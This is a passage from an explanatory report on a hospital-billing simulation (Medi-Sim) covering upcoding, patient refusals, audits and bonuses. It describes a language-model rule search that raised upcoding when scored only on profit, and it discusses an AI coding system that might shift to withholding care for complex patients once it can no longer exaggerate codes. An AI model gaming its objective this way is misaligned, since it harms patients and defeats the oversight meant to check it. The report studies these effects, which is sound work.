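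In the balanced setting, the teams delayed 29% of complex patients but only 1% of simple ones. Their performance scores were negatively correlated with patients' true health (−0.66). The score adds points for health but subtracts them for waiting, refusals and cost, so treating a difficult patient well could lower it.

The researchers then changed one rule at a time. As they raised the audit probability from zero to 50%, upcoding in the balanced setting fell from 63.6% to 0.1%, but the teams' preference for simple patients more than doubled.

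The likely reason is that upcoding had been paying for some of the complex care. Suppose a complex patient costs a hospital $9,000, the correct code pays $8,500 and an exaggerated one pays $10,000. The hospital accepts the patient while it can exaggerate, and gains $1,000. Once audits prevent this, it would lose $500 on the patient, so it refuses. An auditor who counted only false codes would consider the audits a complete success. To protect the patient, the payer would also have to pay more for the correct code.

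Real audits don't always have this effect. When Medicare's recovery auditors looked for unnecessary admissions, the patients hospitals stopped admitting seem to have been the less sick ones. This doesn't conflict with Medi-Sim's result, because Medi-Sim's auditors look for false codes instead.

Larger bonuses generally made the performance score a worse measure of true health. In the balanced setting, its correlation with true health was −0.45 with no bonus and −0.84 with the largest bonus. The smallest bonus, however, slightly improved the correlation. Performance scores were also a poor guide for sharing out beds. When the hospital kept the same total but assigned more of its beds to teams with high scores, average waiting in the balanced setting rose from 1.88 to 2.23 periods. Sharing those beds in fixed proportions left average waiting unchanged.

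### Searching for better rules

In the last experiment, a language model searched for better rules by repeatedly editing short programs that set the incentives, bonuses and other policies, along with parts of the providers' decision rules. The simulator scored each program, and the search built on the best ones. When the score counted only profit, the search increased upcoding from 75.8% to 80.7%. The results were much better when the score combined funds with reputation and penalized upcoding, refusals and unsafe delays.

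| Rule set | Upcoding | Patients refused | Average waiting | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking baseline | 75.8% | 6.8% | 1.78 | 7,288 |
| Best starting rule set | 0% | 5.8% | 1.67 | 5,446 |
| After the search | 0% | 3.3% | 1.73 | 5,481 |

Compared with the profit-seeking baseline, the final rules eliminated upcoding, halved refusals and kept 75% of the funds. The best starting rule set had already eliminated upcoding. The search improved on it by reducing refusals from 5.8% to 3.3%, though waits became slightly longer. When the researchers gave the search only a neutral starting point, it found no improvement.

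The way the final rules eliminated upcoding also limits what a payer could learn from them. The rules impose a 100-point penalty for any code that exceeds the patient's true complexity by more than a set amount, and this penalty is part of the formula the coders use to choose codes. A payer can't change a hospital's judgment directly, so it can only change prices and audits and wait for the hospital to respond.

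The simulated teams also follow fixed formulas, so they don't invent new tricks as a trained model might. The researchers checked that Medi-Sim reproduces the direction of nine known effects, including Dafny's finding about price changes, but they didn't fit it to any real hospital. The figures therefore can't predict how much upcoding or refusals would change in practice. The more useful result is that distortion moved when the rules changed, and the invented $9,000 patient shows that this doesn't depend on a quirk of the simulation.

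Unlike a payer, the developer of an applicant system controls how the system chooses codes and could build in a similar penalty. In Medi-Sim, each patient's true complexity is known, but a developer would need independent reviewers or hard evidence to estimate it. The developer would also have to check what the system does once it can no longer exaggerate. If it starts to withhold requests for complex patients, those patients will be worse off even though its codes are accurate.
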